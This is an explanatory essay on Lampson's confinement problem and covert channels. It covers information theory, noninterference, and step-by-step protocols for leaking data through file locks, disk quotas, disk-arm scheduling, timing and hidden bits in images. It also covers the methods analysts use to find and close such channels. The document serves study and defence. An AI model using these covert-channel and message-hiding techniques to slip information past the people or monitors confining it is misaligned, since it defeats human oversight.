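# The Confinement Problem, Covert Channels and the Limits of Sealed Boundaries

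## Channels, noise and information: the basic terms

In computer security, the confinement problem is how to run a program on confidential data so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller, the person or program that started it. Lampson (1973) named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. The main difficulty is covert channels, paths that carry information although nobody intended them for communication. The terms for discussing them come partly from communication engineering and partly from research on secure operating systems.

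Suppose a woman runs a software company's tax program. The program has to read her income to work out her tax, but the company would like to know her income too. She can forbid the program to send messages over the network or to write files that the company can open. But the company may have another program running on the same machine that can measure how long the tax calculation takes or how busy it keeps the disk. What would it take for her to be sure that nothing gets out?

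### Sending a message over a noisy channel

The theory of communication starts from a sender, a receiver and a channel between them. The channel is the medium that carries the signal, such as a pair of wires or a beam of light. A channel can also carry a signal from one time to another without spanning a distance. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* gives the example of a disk drive, which a computer can write to now and read from the same spot later.

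In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) set aside what messages mean. He argued that what matters to the engineer is that the actual message is one of a set of possible messages, and the system has to work for whichever one the sender picks. The unit of information, the bit, is therefore the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A choice among 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities carries n bits. If the woman's income were equally likely to fall into any of 16 brackets, the company could learn which bracket it is from a four-bit message.

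Noise is any random disturbance that makes the received symbol differ from the sent one. One remedy is repetition. MacKay gives the example of a channel that flips one bit in ten, where the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority value. The receiver now gets a bit wrong only if at least two of the three copies flip, so the error rate drops from 10% to about 3%. Transmission is also three times slower, because each bit of the message takes three uses of the channel. To bring the error rate down to one in 10¹⁵, roughly what a disk drive needs over its lifetime, the sender has to repeat each bit about 60 times.

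An engineer can also counter noise by improving the hardware, with better components or stronger signals. A program leaking a secret usually can't do this, but it can still use a code. The simplest code is repetition. If the program's effect on its surroundings is faint and unreliable, it can repeat that effect until the receiver is confident of having read the bit correctly.

### Mutual information and capacity

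Counting errors is a poor way to measure how much information gets through a noisy channel, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. Shannon considered a sender who emits 1,000 binary symbols a second, 0 and 1 equally often, over a channel that gets one symbol in a hundred wrong. Subtracting the ten expected errors gives a rate of 990 bits a second, which is too high. The same method gives 500 bits a second for a channel whose output is unrelated to its input, because half of the symbols would be right by chance, though the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin.

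Shannon's correction uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

where the sum runs over the values that X can take. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero, and one that lands heads nine times in ten comes out at about 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who has seen Y.

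Let X be what the sender puts into the channel and Y what the receiver gets out. The mutual information between them is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

that is, the receiver's uncertainty before looking at the output, less the uncertainty that is left afterwards. If Y is an exact copy of X, nothing is left and the whole of H(X) has got through. If Y is independent of X, the receiver is as uncertain as before and the mutual information is zero. In Shannon's example the remaining uncertainty comes to 0.081 bits per symbol, or 81 bits a second, so the channel delivers 919 bits a second. For the coin-tossing case the formula gives zero, as it should.

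Shannon also showed why the conditional entropy is the right amount to subtract. He considered an observer who sees both what was sent and what was received, and who sends the receiver corrections over an extra channel. The observer can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if the extra channel can carry at least H(X|Y), here 81 bits a second, but not if it can carry only less.

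Mutual information depends on how the sender behaves. Someone who transmits 0 every time tells the receiver nothing, even over a perfect wire. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, who applied the theory to leaks from secure computers, note that the sender can do nothing about the noise but can decide how often to send each symbol. The capacity of a channel is the most that the sender can achieve by this choice:

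C = max I(X;Y), with the maximum taken over all distributions of X.

In this form the definition gives bits per channel use and applies to memoryless channels, in which each use is independent of earlier ones.

The difference between mutual information and capacity matters in practice to someone guarding a secret. A month of measurements might show no mutual information between the woman's income and the load on the disk, but that would only describe how the tax program behaved during that month. If the company then ships a version that varies the load on purpose, it can use the channel's full capacity, which existed throughout the measurements. Evidence that nothing has leaked therefore gives less assurance than a bound on what could leak.

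### A channel that flips bits

The standard worked example is the binary symmetric channel, which accepts a 0 or a 1 and flips it with probability p. Its capacity follows in a few steps from an identity in Shannon's paper, by which I(X;Y) also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X). For someone who knows the input, the only open question about the output is whether a flip occurred. So H(Y|X) is the entropy of a coin with bias p, which is

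H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and the sender cannot change it. The other term, H(Y), cannot exceed one bit, and it reaches one bit when the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often. The capacity is therefore C = 1 − H(p).

At p = 0 there is no noise and the channel carries one bit per use. At p = 0.11 the value of H(p) is almost exactly one half, so the channel carries about half a bit per use, even though 89 symbols in 100 arrive intact. At p = 0.5 the output is random regardless of the input, and the channel carries nothing. Above 0.5 the capacity rises again. At p = 1 the channel flips every bit, but it carries one bit per use because the receiver can flip them all back. In Shannon's terms, scrambling by a fixed, reversible rule is distortion, and it gives no protection against a receiver who knows the rule.

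The capacity is zero only when p is exactly 0.5. At p = 0.49 it is about 0.0003 bits per use, and whether a channel this weak matters depends on how many times a second the sender can use it.

Shannon proved in 1948 that, at any rate below capacity, there are codes that make the probability of error as small as the sender likes, provided that the blocks of symbols are long enough. No code can do this at a rate above capacity, and for the bit-flipping channel the chance of decoding a message correctly at such a rate goes to zero as the message gets longer. Repeating each symbol also reduces errors, but the more repetitions the sender uses, the closer the rate falls to zero. Moitra (2022), in *Error Correction and Shannon's Noisy Coding Theorem*, writes that until 1948 most scientists thought this loss of rate was unavoidable under any code.

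Moitra sketches a counting argument that explains the limit. Over n uses, the channel flips about pn bits, so the received string almost certainly lies in a cluster of about 2^(nH(p)) strings around the one sent. The receiver can tell two messages apart only if their clusters hardly overlap. Since there are 2ⁿ strings in all, there is room for about 2ⁿ / 2^(nH(p)) = 2^(n(1−H(p))) such clusters. Each can represent a different message, which gives n(1 − H(p)) bits in n uses.

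With one bit in ten flipped, the capacity is about 0.53 bits per use, so in principle a sender can transmit a long message with negligible error at about two uses per bit, compared with 60 for repetition. Shannon's proof shows that good codes exist but doesn't construct one, and Moitra calls the procedure behind the proof hopeless in practice, although later codes are more practical. A defender should still plan for the full capacity, because no code, including any not yet devised, can reliably exceed it. Noise slows a leak but stops it only if it makes the output completely independent of the input.

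### Access control, information flow and noninterference

Most computers protect confidential data by access control, which determines who may read or change which file. This does not answer the woman's question, since she has to let the tax program read her income. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, observe that access control does not control what a program does with data once it has read them. To be safe, the owner of a file would have to grant access only to programs that will not leak it, and access control cannot identify those programs. Encryption, similarly, protects data on the way between two parties but gives no assurance about what the receiving program does after decrypting them.

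Information flow, unlike access, concerns what an observer can infer about a secret from anything the observer can see. Sabelfeld and Myers illustrate this with a short program that has a secret variable h, which is either 0 or 1, and a public variable l, which anyone may read. The program sets l to 0, then changes it to 1 if h is 1. No instruction copies h into l, yet l ends up equal to h. A monitor that checks each assignment as the program runs can catch the leak when h is 1. When h is 0, the second assignment to l never runs, so the monitor detects nothing, but anyone who sees that l is 0 still learns that h is 0.

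For this reason, Sabelfeld and Myers treat confidentiality as a property of all the runs a program could make, which no single run can establish. Shannon started from much the same idea. What a receiver learns from a signal depends on which other signals could have come instead, so silence is informative if the sender might have sent something.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference, a strict condition for forbidding information flow. One user does not interfere with another if nothing the first does affects what the second sees. For example, if Ruth can create, change and delete a file F that did not exist at the start, and she does not interfere with Paul, the system will report to Paul that F does not exist, whatever Ruth has done.

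The formal definition compares two runs of the machine from the same initial state. The first run executes a sequence of commands from all the users, and the second executes the same sequence with Ruth's commands deleted. Ruth does not interfere with Paul if, for every possible sequence, he sees the same thing in both runs. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, states the underlying idea as a definition of flow, in which information flows from one party to another exactly when the first party's actions change the system's behaviour as the second perceives it.

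The same comparison works for secret data. Suppose the tax program runs once on an income of 20,000 and once on 200,000, with everything else equal. The woman must get different results, but confinement requires that nobody else can tell the two runs apart. The same must hold for every other pair of incomes.

Noninterference implies zero capacity. If Paul's view is the same whatever Ruth does, seeing it leaves him exactly as uncertain about her actions as he was before. The mutual information is therefore zero however she behaves, and so is the capacity of any channel from her to him. The bit-flipping channel satisfies noninterference only at p = 0.5, where the input does not affect the odds of receiving a 0 or a 1. Noninterference is all-or-nothing, so the channel fails the test at p = 0.49 even though its capacity there is only slightly above zero.

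Rushby saw an advantage in noninterference over older security models, which defined security in terms of access control. A definition tied to one mechanism gives no guidance where that mechanism is inadequate, and it is easy to build a system that satisfies the definition but is plainly insecure. Noninterference specifies what must be true of a secure system but not how to achieve it. It therefore rules out leaks by any route, provided the description of the system includes everything the observer can see.

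That proviso is important because Goguen and Meseguer assume that one mathematical function captures all the information the system gives its users. They acknowledge that users can presumably get information in other ways, outside the system, but they do not try to describe these. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a smart card, which draws its electricity from the terminal it is inserted into. An untrusted terminal can measure how much electricity the card draws while computing. A program may therefore be secure on an abstract computer that needs no power but leak information when it runs on a real one. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that a system protects confidential information only relative to a model of what attackers and users can observe.

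The first question is whether anyone can seal off a computer program so completely that only its caller learns anything from it. It comes first because the designer of a program can at least list what an observer sees. The second question is whether any part of the physical world can be sealed off from the rest. It arises because every computer is also a physical object, which draws power and gives off heat.

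## Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson's 1973 note describes three parties. The customer is a program with confidential data that needs processing. The service is the program that processes it, and the owner supplied the service and may want the data. In the tax example, the woman is the customer, the tax program is the service and the software company is the owner. The service may be proprietary, so the customer may not be able to inspect its code.

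Lampson assumes that access control works, so the service can reach only the data that the customer grants it. It can still harm the customer by giving wrong answers or by leaking the data to the service's owner. Lampson saw no general technical cure for wrong answers short of certifying the program, but the customer can at least use them as evidence to claim compensation. A leak usually leaves no trace. The woman gets a correct tax return and finds her files as she left them, whether or not the company now knows her income.

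Jonathan Millen, a computer scientist who worked on covert channels for decades, made a similar point in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser. He added that the victims of an attack are as reluctant as the perpetrators to acknowledge it. His only evidence of real attacks before 1999 was that Robert Morris, once chief scientist of the US National Computer Security Center, had said at a workshop, without giving details, that there had been some. A lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that covert channels are harmless.

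The aim is to confine any program, even one written to leak information. Lampson required only that no confined program be able to leak, so a solution may stop some programs from working, and it does not have to identify which programs were written to leak.

### Seven ways to leak

The note lists seven possible leaks, which Lampson numbers from 0 to 6:

0. The service remembers the data and hands them over the next time its owner calls it.
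1. The service writes the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory, where the owner can pick them up at any time.
2. The service creates a temporary file and gives its owner access to it. The owner checks for the file at intervals and reads it before the service finishes and the file disappears.
3. The service sends a message to a program that its owner controls, using the system's normal facility for this.
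4. The service encodes the data in the bill for its work.
5. The service signals to its owner by opening and closing files, even if it has permission only to read them.
6. The service varies how heavily it uses the machine, and a program running at the same time observes the effect on the system's performance.

The first four use ordinary facilities in ordinary ways. The bill is harder to deal with because the owner has to get a copy of it. If the customer's income falls into one of 16 brackets, the tax program could reveal the bracket through the last two digits of the price. Lampson estimated that a restricted form of bill would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but thought that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. The service can also encode data in the amount of computer time it uses, which reaches the owner if he pays for that time. The customer can prevent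 this by paying for it herself.

Lampson credited leaks 5 and 6 to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. In leak 6, the service might alternate between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk. It might also change its paging rate, which is how often the system moves blocks of its memory to and from the disk. Other programs affect performance too, so the channel is noisy, but with a suitable code, any effect on performance greater than zero can carry a message.

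### Sending one bit through a file lock

Leak 5 exploits a common safety feature that stops one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. Suppose the service is allowed to read a certain file and the service's owner is allowed to write to it. The owner's attempt to open the file for writing fails if the service has it open and succeeds otherwise. The service can therefore signal the owner by opening or closing the file, whatever the file contains. The owner can signal the service in the same way.

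To send a stream of bits, the two programs need three such files, which Lampson calls data, sendclock and receiveclock. The data file carries the bit, with open standing for 1 and closed for 0. The two clock files let each program tell the other when it is ready. All three files start closed. To send a 1, the programs take these steps:

1. The service opens the data file, then opens sendclock to announce that the bit is ready.
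2. The owner's program has been trying to open sendclock over and over, closing it again each time it succeeded. Now the attempt fails. The program tries the data file, fails again and records a 1. It then opens receiveclock to confirm.
3. The service finds that receiveclock is open and closes sendclock.
4. The owner's program finds that sendclock is closed and closes receiveclock.
5. The service finds that receiveclock is closed, and both programs are ready for the next bit.

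To send a 0, the service leaves the data file closed in step 1, so the owner's attempt to open it in step 2 succeeds.

The clock files are necessary because the operating system decides when each program runs, and neither program can predict the other's pace. Without sendclock, the owner could not tell two 1s in a row from a single 1 that lasted longer. Without receiveclock, the service might change the data file before the owner had read it. A 1993 guide by the National Computer Security Center, part of the series known as *The Rainbow Books*, describes more generally how a covert channel may need one variable for the data and two for synchronisation, one in each direction.

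The service never writes to a file or sends a message. It only opens and closes files that it has permission to read, so a check of access rights would find nothing wrong.

### The rules, from isolation to masking

Lampson's first condition is that a confined program have no memory from one call to the next. He thought that most systems of the time could easily enforce this. In the programming language ALGOL, for instance, a procedure meets the condition if it refers to no global variables and has no "own" variables, which keep their values between calls. The condition blocks only leak 0, because a program without memory can still pass data to something outside itself.

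The next rule, total isolation, closes those paths by forbidding a confined program to call any other program. A "call" here means any transfer of control that the confined program causes. The rule is sufficient for confinement, but Lampson rejected it as quite impractical. A program can do very little on a shared machine without calling the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages the machine for all programs. Opening a file is such a call, and leak 5 shows that it can carry data even when it looks innocent. Leak 6 shows that a program also calls the supervisor implicitly whenever it uses the disk, needs a block of memory that the system has moved there, or reaches the end of its turn on the processor.

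Transitivity is a weaker rule that lets a confined program call other programs, provided that each one is either confined or trusted. Confinement is a constraint on how a program runs, and the system can impose it on any program except the supervisor. The tax program may therefore call a library of tax tables if the library is also confined. Because the supervisor cannot be confined, Lampson said that the customer may trust it, which means believing that it will not leak the data or help a confined program to do so.

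This puts most of the burden on the supervisor. The customer's belief does not make it trustworthy, and leaks 5 and 6 both pass through a supervisor that is doing its normal work. To deserve the trust, it has to block every channel through which a confined program could leak. Lampson sorted these channels into three classes:

- storage that the supervisor maintains, which the service can write and an unconfined program can read (leaks 0 to 3 and leak 5);
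- legitimate channels, which the service has a proper reason to use, such as the bill (leak 4);
- covert channels, which nobody intended for transferring information at all, such as the effect on system load (leak 6).

Only the last class is covert in Lampson's own sense, although later writers also count storage channels as covert.

Lampson thought that fairly straightforward techniques could stop leaks through storage. The supervisor can stop the file-lock leak by copying a file when someone tries to write to it while a confined program is reading it. The confined program continues with the copy, and the writer is never refused. Identifying every kind of storage that the supervisor maintains is harder.

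For the other two classes, Lampson proposed masking, which means that the caller, not the confined program, must determine everything that goes into the channel. Customers would then decide their own bills, as they already do in industrial purchasing, though Lampson admitted that the idea seems absurd at first. A buyer sends a purchase order that states the price, and the seller can accept or reject it. Similarly, the service's owner can publish its charging rules, the customer can work out the bill from them, and the service can refuse the call if the bill is wrong. A trusted intermediary could do the calculation automatically.

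Masking works because the service no longer influences what the owner sees. If the woman sets the bill, the tax program cannot use the bill's last two digits to signal her income. The bill may still reveal something about her, such as how many income sources she has if the company charges by that number. But she can see this from the published charges and decide whether to go ahead. The right to reject a call can also leak data, which the note does not discuss. If the service could read the data before deciding, and its owner learned of any rejection, it could send the owner one bit by choosing whether to reject the call.

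The customer can write the bill herself, but she needs the supervisor to control the load on the machine. Lampson therefore added an enforcement rule requiring the supervisor to make the program's effect on covert channels match what the caller specified. Suppose the customer specifies ten seconds of running time and a hundred disk accesses. If the tax program finishes early, the supervisor has to hold back the result until the ten seconds are up, and if the program reads the disk only sixty times, the supervisor has to add forty accesses. Lampson called this conceptually straightforward, but said it might use a lot of resources. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding alternative of limiting the capacity of the covert channels without closing them.

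### Did Lampson think confinement was impossible?

Later summaries can make Lampson's note sound like an argument that confinement is impossible. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, which is about how much harm a small leak can do, Schroeder de Witt (2026) writes that Lampson suspected that guaranteeing confinement "may be routinely impossible" in even moderately complicated systems.

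Lampson is more hopeful in the text of the note. He concedes that a trustworthy supervisor is hard to write, but says he will argue in the rest of the note that it is possible. He says the number of channels in a supervisor is surprisingly large but certainly not infinite. However, he doubts that anyone will find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

A supervisor might block every channel without anyone being able to prove it, so Lampson's doubt is not a claim of impossibility. But if a guarantee requires a proof, the pessimistic conclusion follows fairly directly from that doubt. Schroeder de Witt's paraphrase is therefore a reasonable inference from the note, but not Lampson's own conclusion.

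The paraphrase differs from the note in two other ways. Schroeder de Witt asks whether a system can be confined without losing any utility, whereas Lampson accepted that some programs would not work when confined. Schroeder de Witt also presents reducing a channel's capacity as the remedy when the channel cannot be removed, whereas Lampson presented it as a way to save money for a customer who did not want to pay for full enforcement.

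Lampson's claim was modest. He called his reasoning a plausibility argument, and concluded only that implementing the principles might be feasible. Four decades later he was more pessimistic. In *Perspectives on Security*, a set of conference slides, Lampson (2015) reviewed systems that label data and control where it may flow, and judged that none had so far been practical. He also listed timing, radiation and power as covert channels, and commented that "Abstractions don't keep secrets". By then he thought that people could, at best, make simple things secure.

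### Channels that nobody has listed

The weakest step in Lampson's 1973 argument is the list of channels. Masking requires the caller to specify what goes into each channel, and enforcement requires the supervisor to hold the program to that specification. If nobody has noticed that other programs can observe a certain effect, the caller can't specify it and the supervisor has nothing to enforce. Lampson said that his examples covered the possibilities he had been able to think of, and he treated them as a sufficient list for the sake of the argument.

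A careful analysis can easily miss a channel. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a meeting at the MITRE Corporation about an experimental security kernel, a small supervisor designed to keep data of different classification levels apart. He had just proved that the kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, a standard set of access rules that forbids programs from reading data above their own level or writing data below it. The kernel's designer then explained that a high-level program could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota, which the lower-level program could detect. The proof was sound, but designers do not normally regard a disk quota as data, so a model of access to data can easily omit it.

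Ordinary debugging does not solve this problem either. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software functioning properly. The file lock in leak 5, for example, works as its designer intended. An analyst has to look for information that correct behaviour reveals, and there may be no error to guide the search.

The guide in *The Rainbow Books* compares the materials an analyst can search for covert channels. Reference manuals exist for every system, but they describe it only as a black box, so the analyst has to guess at channels by analogy with other systems. Formal specifications are more detailed and allow the analyst to find problems before anyone builds the system. But a study of the Honeywell SCOMP, a secure system, found that a significant amount of its code had no counterpart in the specification. This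 included code for debugging and performance monitoring, which the designers considered irrelevant to security but which can contain variables that a leaking program could use. Source code potentially reveals all the storage channels except those caused by hardware, but in 1993 analysing it took a great deal of skilled labour and few tools existed to help.

Hardware adds channels that analysts cannot find by studying the software alone. For instance, two programs on separate processors may share a path to memory, and each can slow the other by using it. Millen told Muehlhauser in an interview that everything beneath a system's secure interface is a potential source of vulnerabilities.

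A list of channels can also mislead an analyst who checks them one at a time. Browne (1994), in *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis*, constructed a small system to show this. It has two secret inputs and three public outputs, each 0 or 1. At every clock tick, the system reads the inputs and produces the outputs at random, with probabilities that depend on the inputs.

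Whatever the inputs are, each output is 0 or 1 equally often, and any two outputs show all four combinations equally often. Every channel that uses only one or two outputs therefore has zero capacity. But the three outputs together do depend on the inputs. In Browne's tables, the chance that the three outputs contain an even number of 1s is 13/18 for one pair of inputs and 1/8 for another. If a sender switches between these two pairs, using each half the time, the mutual information is about 0.29 bits per tick. An analyst who tested only the channels with one or two outputs would miss this.

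Browne used the example to define a complete list of channels as one where watching all the channels together tells an observer as much about the secrets as watching the system's entire output. By this test, a short list can be better than a long one. Browne imagined two analysts who had each found only channels of zero capacity. The longer list included complicated channels with several outputs but left out the second output altogether, so it was incomplete. The much shorter list was complete, although the capacity of its channels working together still had to be calculated.

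The supervisor therefore cannot safely leave an effect unmasked just because it reveals nothing by itself, since the owner may be able to combine several channels that each have zero capacity to get information. If the supervisor masks every channel on a complete list, the owner can learn nothing more from the remaining output.

Browne also stated the test as an equality. For an observer who already knows everything they are permitted to know, the remaining uncertainty about the system's output must equal the uncertainty due to covert channels plus genuine noise. If the listed channels and the noise do not account for all of it, the list is incomplete. This makes completeness a precise property that an analyst can in principle check, which is more than Lampson expected, but only for a system whose output the analyst has fully described. If the description omits the machine's power draw and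 the owner can measure it, a list can pass the test and still miss a channel.

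## Storage channels and timing channels

Later writers use the word "covert" more broadly than Lampson did, applying it to storage channels as well as to effects such as system load. *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, Kemmerer's 1983 paper on how to search for leaks, calls a channel overt if it passes information through an object that people normally regard as a container for data, such as a file or a buffer. A covert channel uses something else, such as a file lock, a flag showing that a device is busy, or the passing of time. Kemmerer noted that this departs from Lampson's usage.

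*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (National Computer Security Center, 1993), part of *The Rainbow Books*, collects several other definitions. Under one from 1990, a path between two programs is covert if the rules that the system is supposed to enforce forbid those programs to communicate. If the rules forbid all communication between a secret program and a public one, a path in either direction is covert. If they let information flow from the public program to the secret one, only a path from the secret program to the public one is covert.

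This definition also applies to rules that protect a program from bad input, where the forbidden information flows into the program. The guide's example is an accounts program that prints cheques and contains a Trojan horse, hidden code that works against the program's user. Someone with no authority over payments could make the program print a cheque by signalling to the hidden code through a covert channel.

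### The disk quota and the delayed reply

Kemmerer distinguished storage channels from timing channels by what the sender changes. In a storage channel, the sender changes an item of data and the receiver reads its value. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long the receiver takes to do something, and the receiver interprets the delay.

Moskowitz and Kang define a storage channel as one where the receiver gets different answers that all take the same time to arrive, and a timing channel as one where the receiver gets the same answer at different times. For example, if a program asks for a resource and the system replies yes or no, the channel is a storage channel. If the reply is always yes but the delay varies, it is a timing channel. They call a channel mixed if both the answer and its timing vary.

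The distinction between storage and timing channels affected anyone building computers for the US Defense Department, whose evaluation criteria are known as the Orange Book. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, class B2 systems had to meet limits only on storage channels, while limits on timing channels began at the next class, B3.

The disk quota that Millen learned about at MITRE is a storage channel. Suppose a high-level program and a low-level program share an allowance of disk space. The high-level program sends a 1 by filling the remaining space with its own files, and a 0 by deleting some of them. The low-level program then tries to add to one of its own files, and reads an error message as 1 and success as 0.

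Moskowitz and Kang illustrate a timing channel with a payroll database. The hours an employee has worked are low-level data, and the employee's pay is high-level data. Each week a low-level program signals the high-level pay module to calculate the wages, waits for a reply and then resets the hours to zero. Without the wait, it might erase the hours before the pay module had read them. The reply is always the same, but the pay module controls its timing. It could, for example, reply after one second to send a 0 and after two seconds to send a 1.

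The two examples also differ in how long the message lasts. The disk stays full until somebody frees space, so the low-level program can check it an hour later. The time of the payroll reply is lost unless the receiver notes it when the reply arrives. The National Computer Security Center offers this as one way to think of the difference between storage and timing channels.

### Side channels and hidden messages

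Kemmerer assumed that the sender and the receiver collude. A side channel uses the same kinds of physical effect, but its sender does not intend to send anything. One example is the smart card whose electricity use reveals what it is computing. An honest tax program might leak information this way if it took longer to process complicated incomes. In *Secret Spilling Drive*, Juffinger, Rauscher and colleagues studied timing channels in ordinary solid-state drives, where programs compete for a limited number of operations. They found that this competition can reveal what a user is doing.

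*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes side channels, which a malicious user can exploit without planting any program, typically because they show how busy the system is at each security level. An installation that had checked all its software for Trojan horses could therefore tolerate most covert channels, but not side channels.

An honest program does not choose its behaviour to suit a listener, so a side channel delivers only the mutual information that the program's normal behaviour happens to produce. That information cannot exceed the capacity of the path, so closing the path to a deliberate sender also closes the side channel. Closing the side channel, however, can leave the path open to a deliberate sender. If a programmer rewrites the honest tax program to take equally long for every income, a hostile program could still vary its running time on the same machine.

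Messages hidden in permitted traffic are a separate problem. The two parties may talk to each other, but someone restricts what they may say. Millen calls this information hiding, and counts Lampson's legitimate channels, such as the bill, as examples of it. In the standard example, the sender replaces the last two bits of each pixel in a picture, a change that nobody would notice. A picture of a million pixels could carry two million bits this way. A sender can also signal one bit by choosing which of two keys to use when signing a permitted message.

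Millen admits that the terms overlap. When people first smuggled data in the headers of network messages, researchers called the result a network covert channel, mostly because the term "information hiding" did not exist yet. But the defences differ. A guard who finds a covert channel can try to close it, since nobody was supposed to communicate through it, while one who finds a message hidden in a picture has to remove the message and still deliver the picture.

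### The shared resource matrix

In Kemmerer's method, the analyst first lists every resource that more than one program can use and breaks each one down into attributes. This breakdown is necessary because one program might be able to find out only whether a file is locked, and another only how big the same file is. The analyst then lists the system's operations and marks whether each one can reference (R) or modify (M) each attribute.

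Kemmerer demonstrated the method on a small invented system. A program has to open a file before reading it, and the system keeps an "in-use set" of the programs that have the file open. A program has to lock a file before writing to it, and it can lock the file only if the in-use set is empty. The table below shows three of the attributes and six of the eight operations.

| Attribute of the file | Write | Read | Open | Close | Lock | Ask if locked |
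|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | M | R | | | | |
| In-use set | | R | R, M | R, M | R | |
| Locked or not | R | | R | | R, M | R |

A row indicates a possible channel if the sender can use an operation marked M and the receiver can use one marked R. The row for the file's contents meets this test, but reading and writing are overt and access control already covers them. Lampson's file-lock leak appears in the row for the in-use set. A confined program with permission to read the file can change the in-use set by opening and closing the file. When an outside program with permission to write to the file tries to lock it, the result depends on the in-use set.

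In this system, however, an attempt to lock an open file has no effect, and the program gets no error message. To receive the bit, the program has to ask afterwards whether the file is locked. The table has no R for the in-use set under "Ask if locked", because that operation refers only to the lock. Kemmerer therefore added a step that traces indirect references. The answer depends on the lock, and the operation that sets the lock depends on the in-use set, so the analyst adds the missing R. The analyst repeats this step until there is nothing more to add.

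Kemmerer gave four conditions for a storage channel:

- both programs have access to the same attribute;
- the sender can make it change;
- the receiver can detect the change;
- the two programs have some way to start communicating and keep in step.

The matrix lets an analyst discard every attribute that fails any of the first three criteria. For the fourth, the analyst has to think of a way to use the channel, which Kemmerer said takes "imagination and insight". He claimed the method increases confidence that the analyst has found every channel, but does not guarantee it.

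A timing channel requires that the sender can change the receiver's response time and that both programs have access to a time reference, such as a clock. Kemmerer pointed out that programs on a shared processor always have one attribute in common, the processor's response time, so the matrix narrows the search for timing channels much less. For example, two programs can agree on a series of moments without sharing a file, and the sender can run at a given moment to send a 1 or stay idle to send a 0. The receiver can tell which because the two programs cannot both run at once.

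In 1993 the National Computer Security Center judged that the matrix was no more effective for timing channels than examining each operating system request ad hoc. Automated tools did not help either, because they worked from formal specifications written in languages that did not deal with timing.

### A channel that fits both definitions

Millen complained, half in jest, that storage and timing channels would be easier to tell apart if Schaefer had not come up with the disk-arm channel, which dates from 1977. It exploits a disk whose arm moves across numbered rings called cylinders. To save movement, the system handles requests much as a lift does, with the arm continuing in one direction until no requests are left ahead of it and then turning round.

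In the version that the National Computer Security Center describes, the receiver owns cylinders 51 to 59 and the sender has permission to read them. To send one bit, the programs take these steps:

1. The receiver requests cylinder 55, waits until the disk has read it and gives up the processor.
2. The sender requests cylinder 53 to send a 0 or cylinder 57 to send a 1, and gives up the processor.
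3. The receiver requests cylinders 58 and 52, and notes which request finishes first.

If the sender chose 53, the arm is moving down, so it reaches 52 before it turns back for 58. If the sender chose 57, the arm is moving up and reaches 58 first.

The disk-arm channel could be either kind of channel by Kemmerer's definitions. The sender changes the arm's position and direction, and the receiver learns them, as in a storage channel. But the sender also changes how long each of the receiver's requests takes, as in a timing channel. Under Moskowitz and Kang's definitions, the classification depends on what counts as an answer. If the answer is the order in which the two requests finish, the receiver gets different answers after the same amount of arm movement. If each finished request is an answer, the receiver gets the same answers at different times.

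The definitions can also classify a simpler channel differently. In Lampson's file-lock leak, the programs use two extra files to signal when to send and when to read. Suppose they drop these files and instead use the data file once a second by the system clock. The National Computer Security Center would now call this a timing channel, because the programs rely on a common time reference. Under Moskowitz and Kang's definition it is still a storage channel, because the owner's attempt to open the file either succeeds or fails. The Center concluded that storage and timing channels are not fundamentally different in theory, and kept the two terms only for consistency with the Orange Book.

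Wray (1991), in *An analysis of covert timing channels*, questioned the division and proposed a model in which one channel can have features of both kinds. In this analysis, a timing channel needs two clocks, each of which can be any series of events, and the receiver gets the message by comparing them. In the payroll example, the receiver compares the arrival of replies with an ordinary clock. In the disk-arm example, it compares the completion of one request with the completion of another, and the sender determines which comes first. The disk-arm channel looks like a storage channel because the receiver never checks the time, but it depends on the relative timing of two events.

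Modern storage devices have similar channels. Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Sync+Sync*, built one from fsync, which a program calls to ensure its file has reached the storage device. The call takes significantly longer if another program calls fsync at the same time. A sender can therefore signal by calling fsync or staying idle while the receiver times its own calls.

### Taking away the clock

An obvious defence against timing channels is to take away the receiver's clock. Steven Lipner considered this in a 1975 comment on Lampson's note. According to the lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, the proposal was to give each program access only to a virtual time that depends on its own activity. A program that had executed a million instructions would read the same time whether other programs had delayed it by a millisecond or an hour.

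Lipner was unsure whether this was possible, because users also have a sense of time outside the system. The operating system can control the information available to its programs, but an employee of the software company could still use a wristwatch to note when the receiving program displays its next result.

Programs can also make their own clocks inside the machine. The National Computer Security Center describes an arrangement with three processors. The first runs a program that only increments a number in shared memory. The receiver, on the second, reads the number, performs two operations that need a central lock, and reads the number again. The sender, on the third, delays the receiver by using the lock at the same time, so the number rises further between the two readings. Resetting the system clock whenever a processor switches between programs would not affect this counter, and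 it could make the system useless because many functions need a continuous measure of real time.

Virtual time would stop the disk-arm channel only if it also controlled the order in which requests appear to finish. The Center suggests hiding results from a program until the disk has handled every queued request. This removes the receiver's second clock but leaves the disk underused.

Lipner concluded that a system could close storage channels and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. He expected the channels that Lampson called covert to be very difficult to close at best, and perhaps impossible where programs share physical resources.

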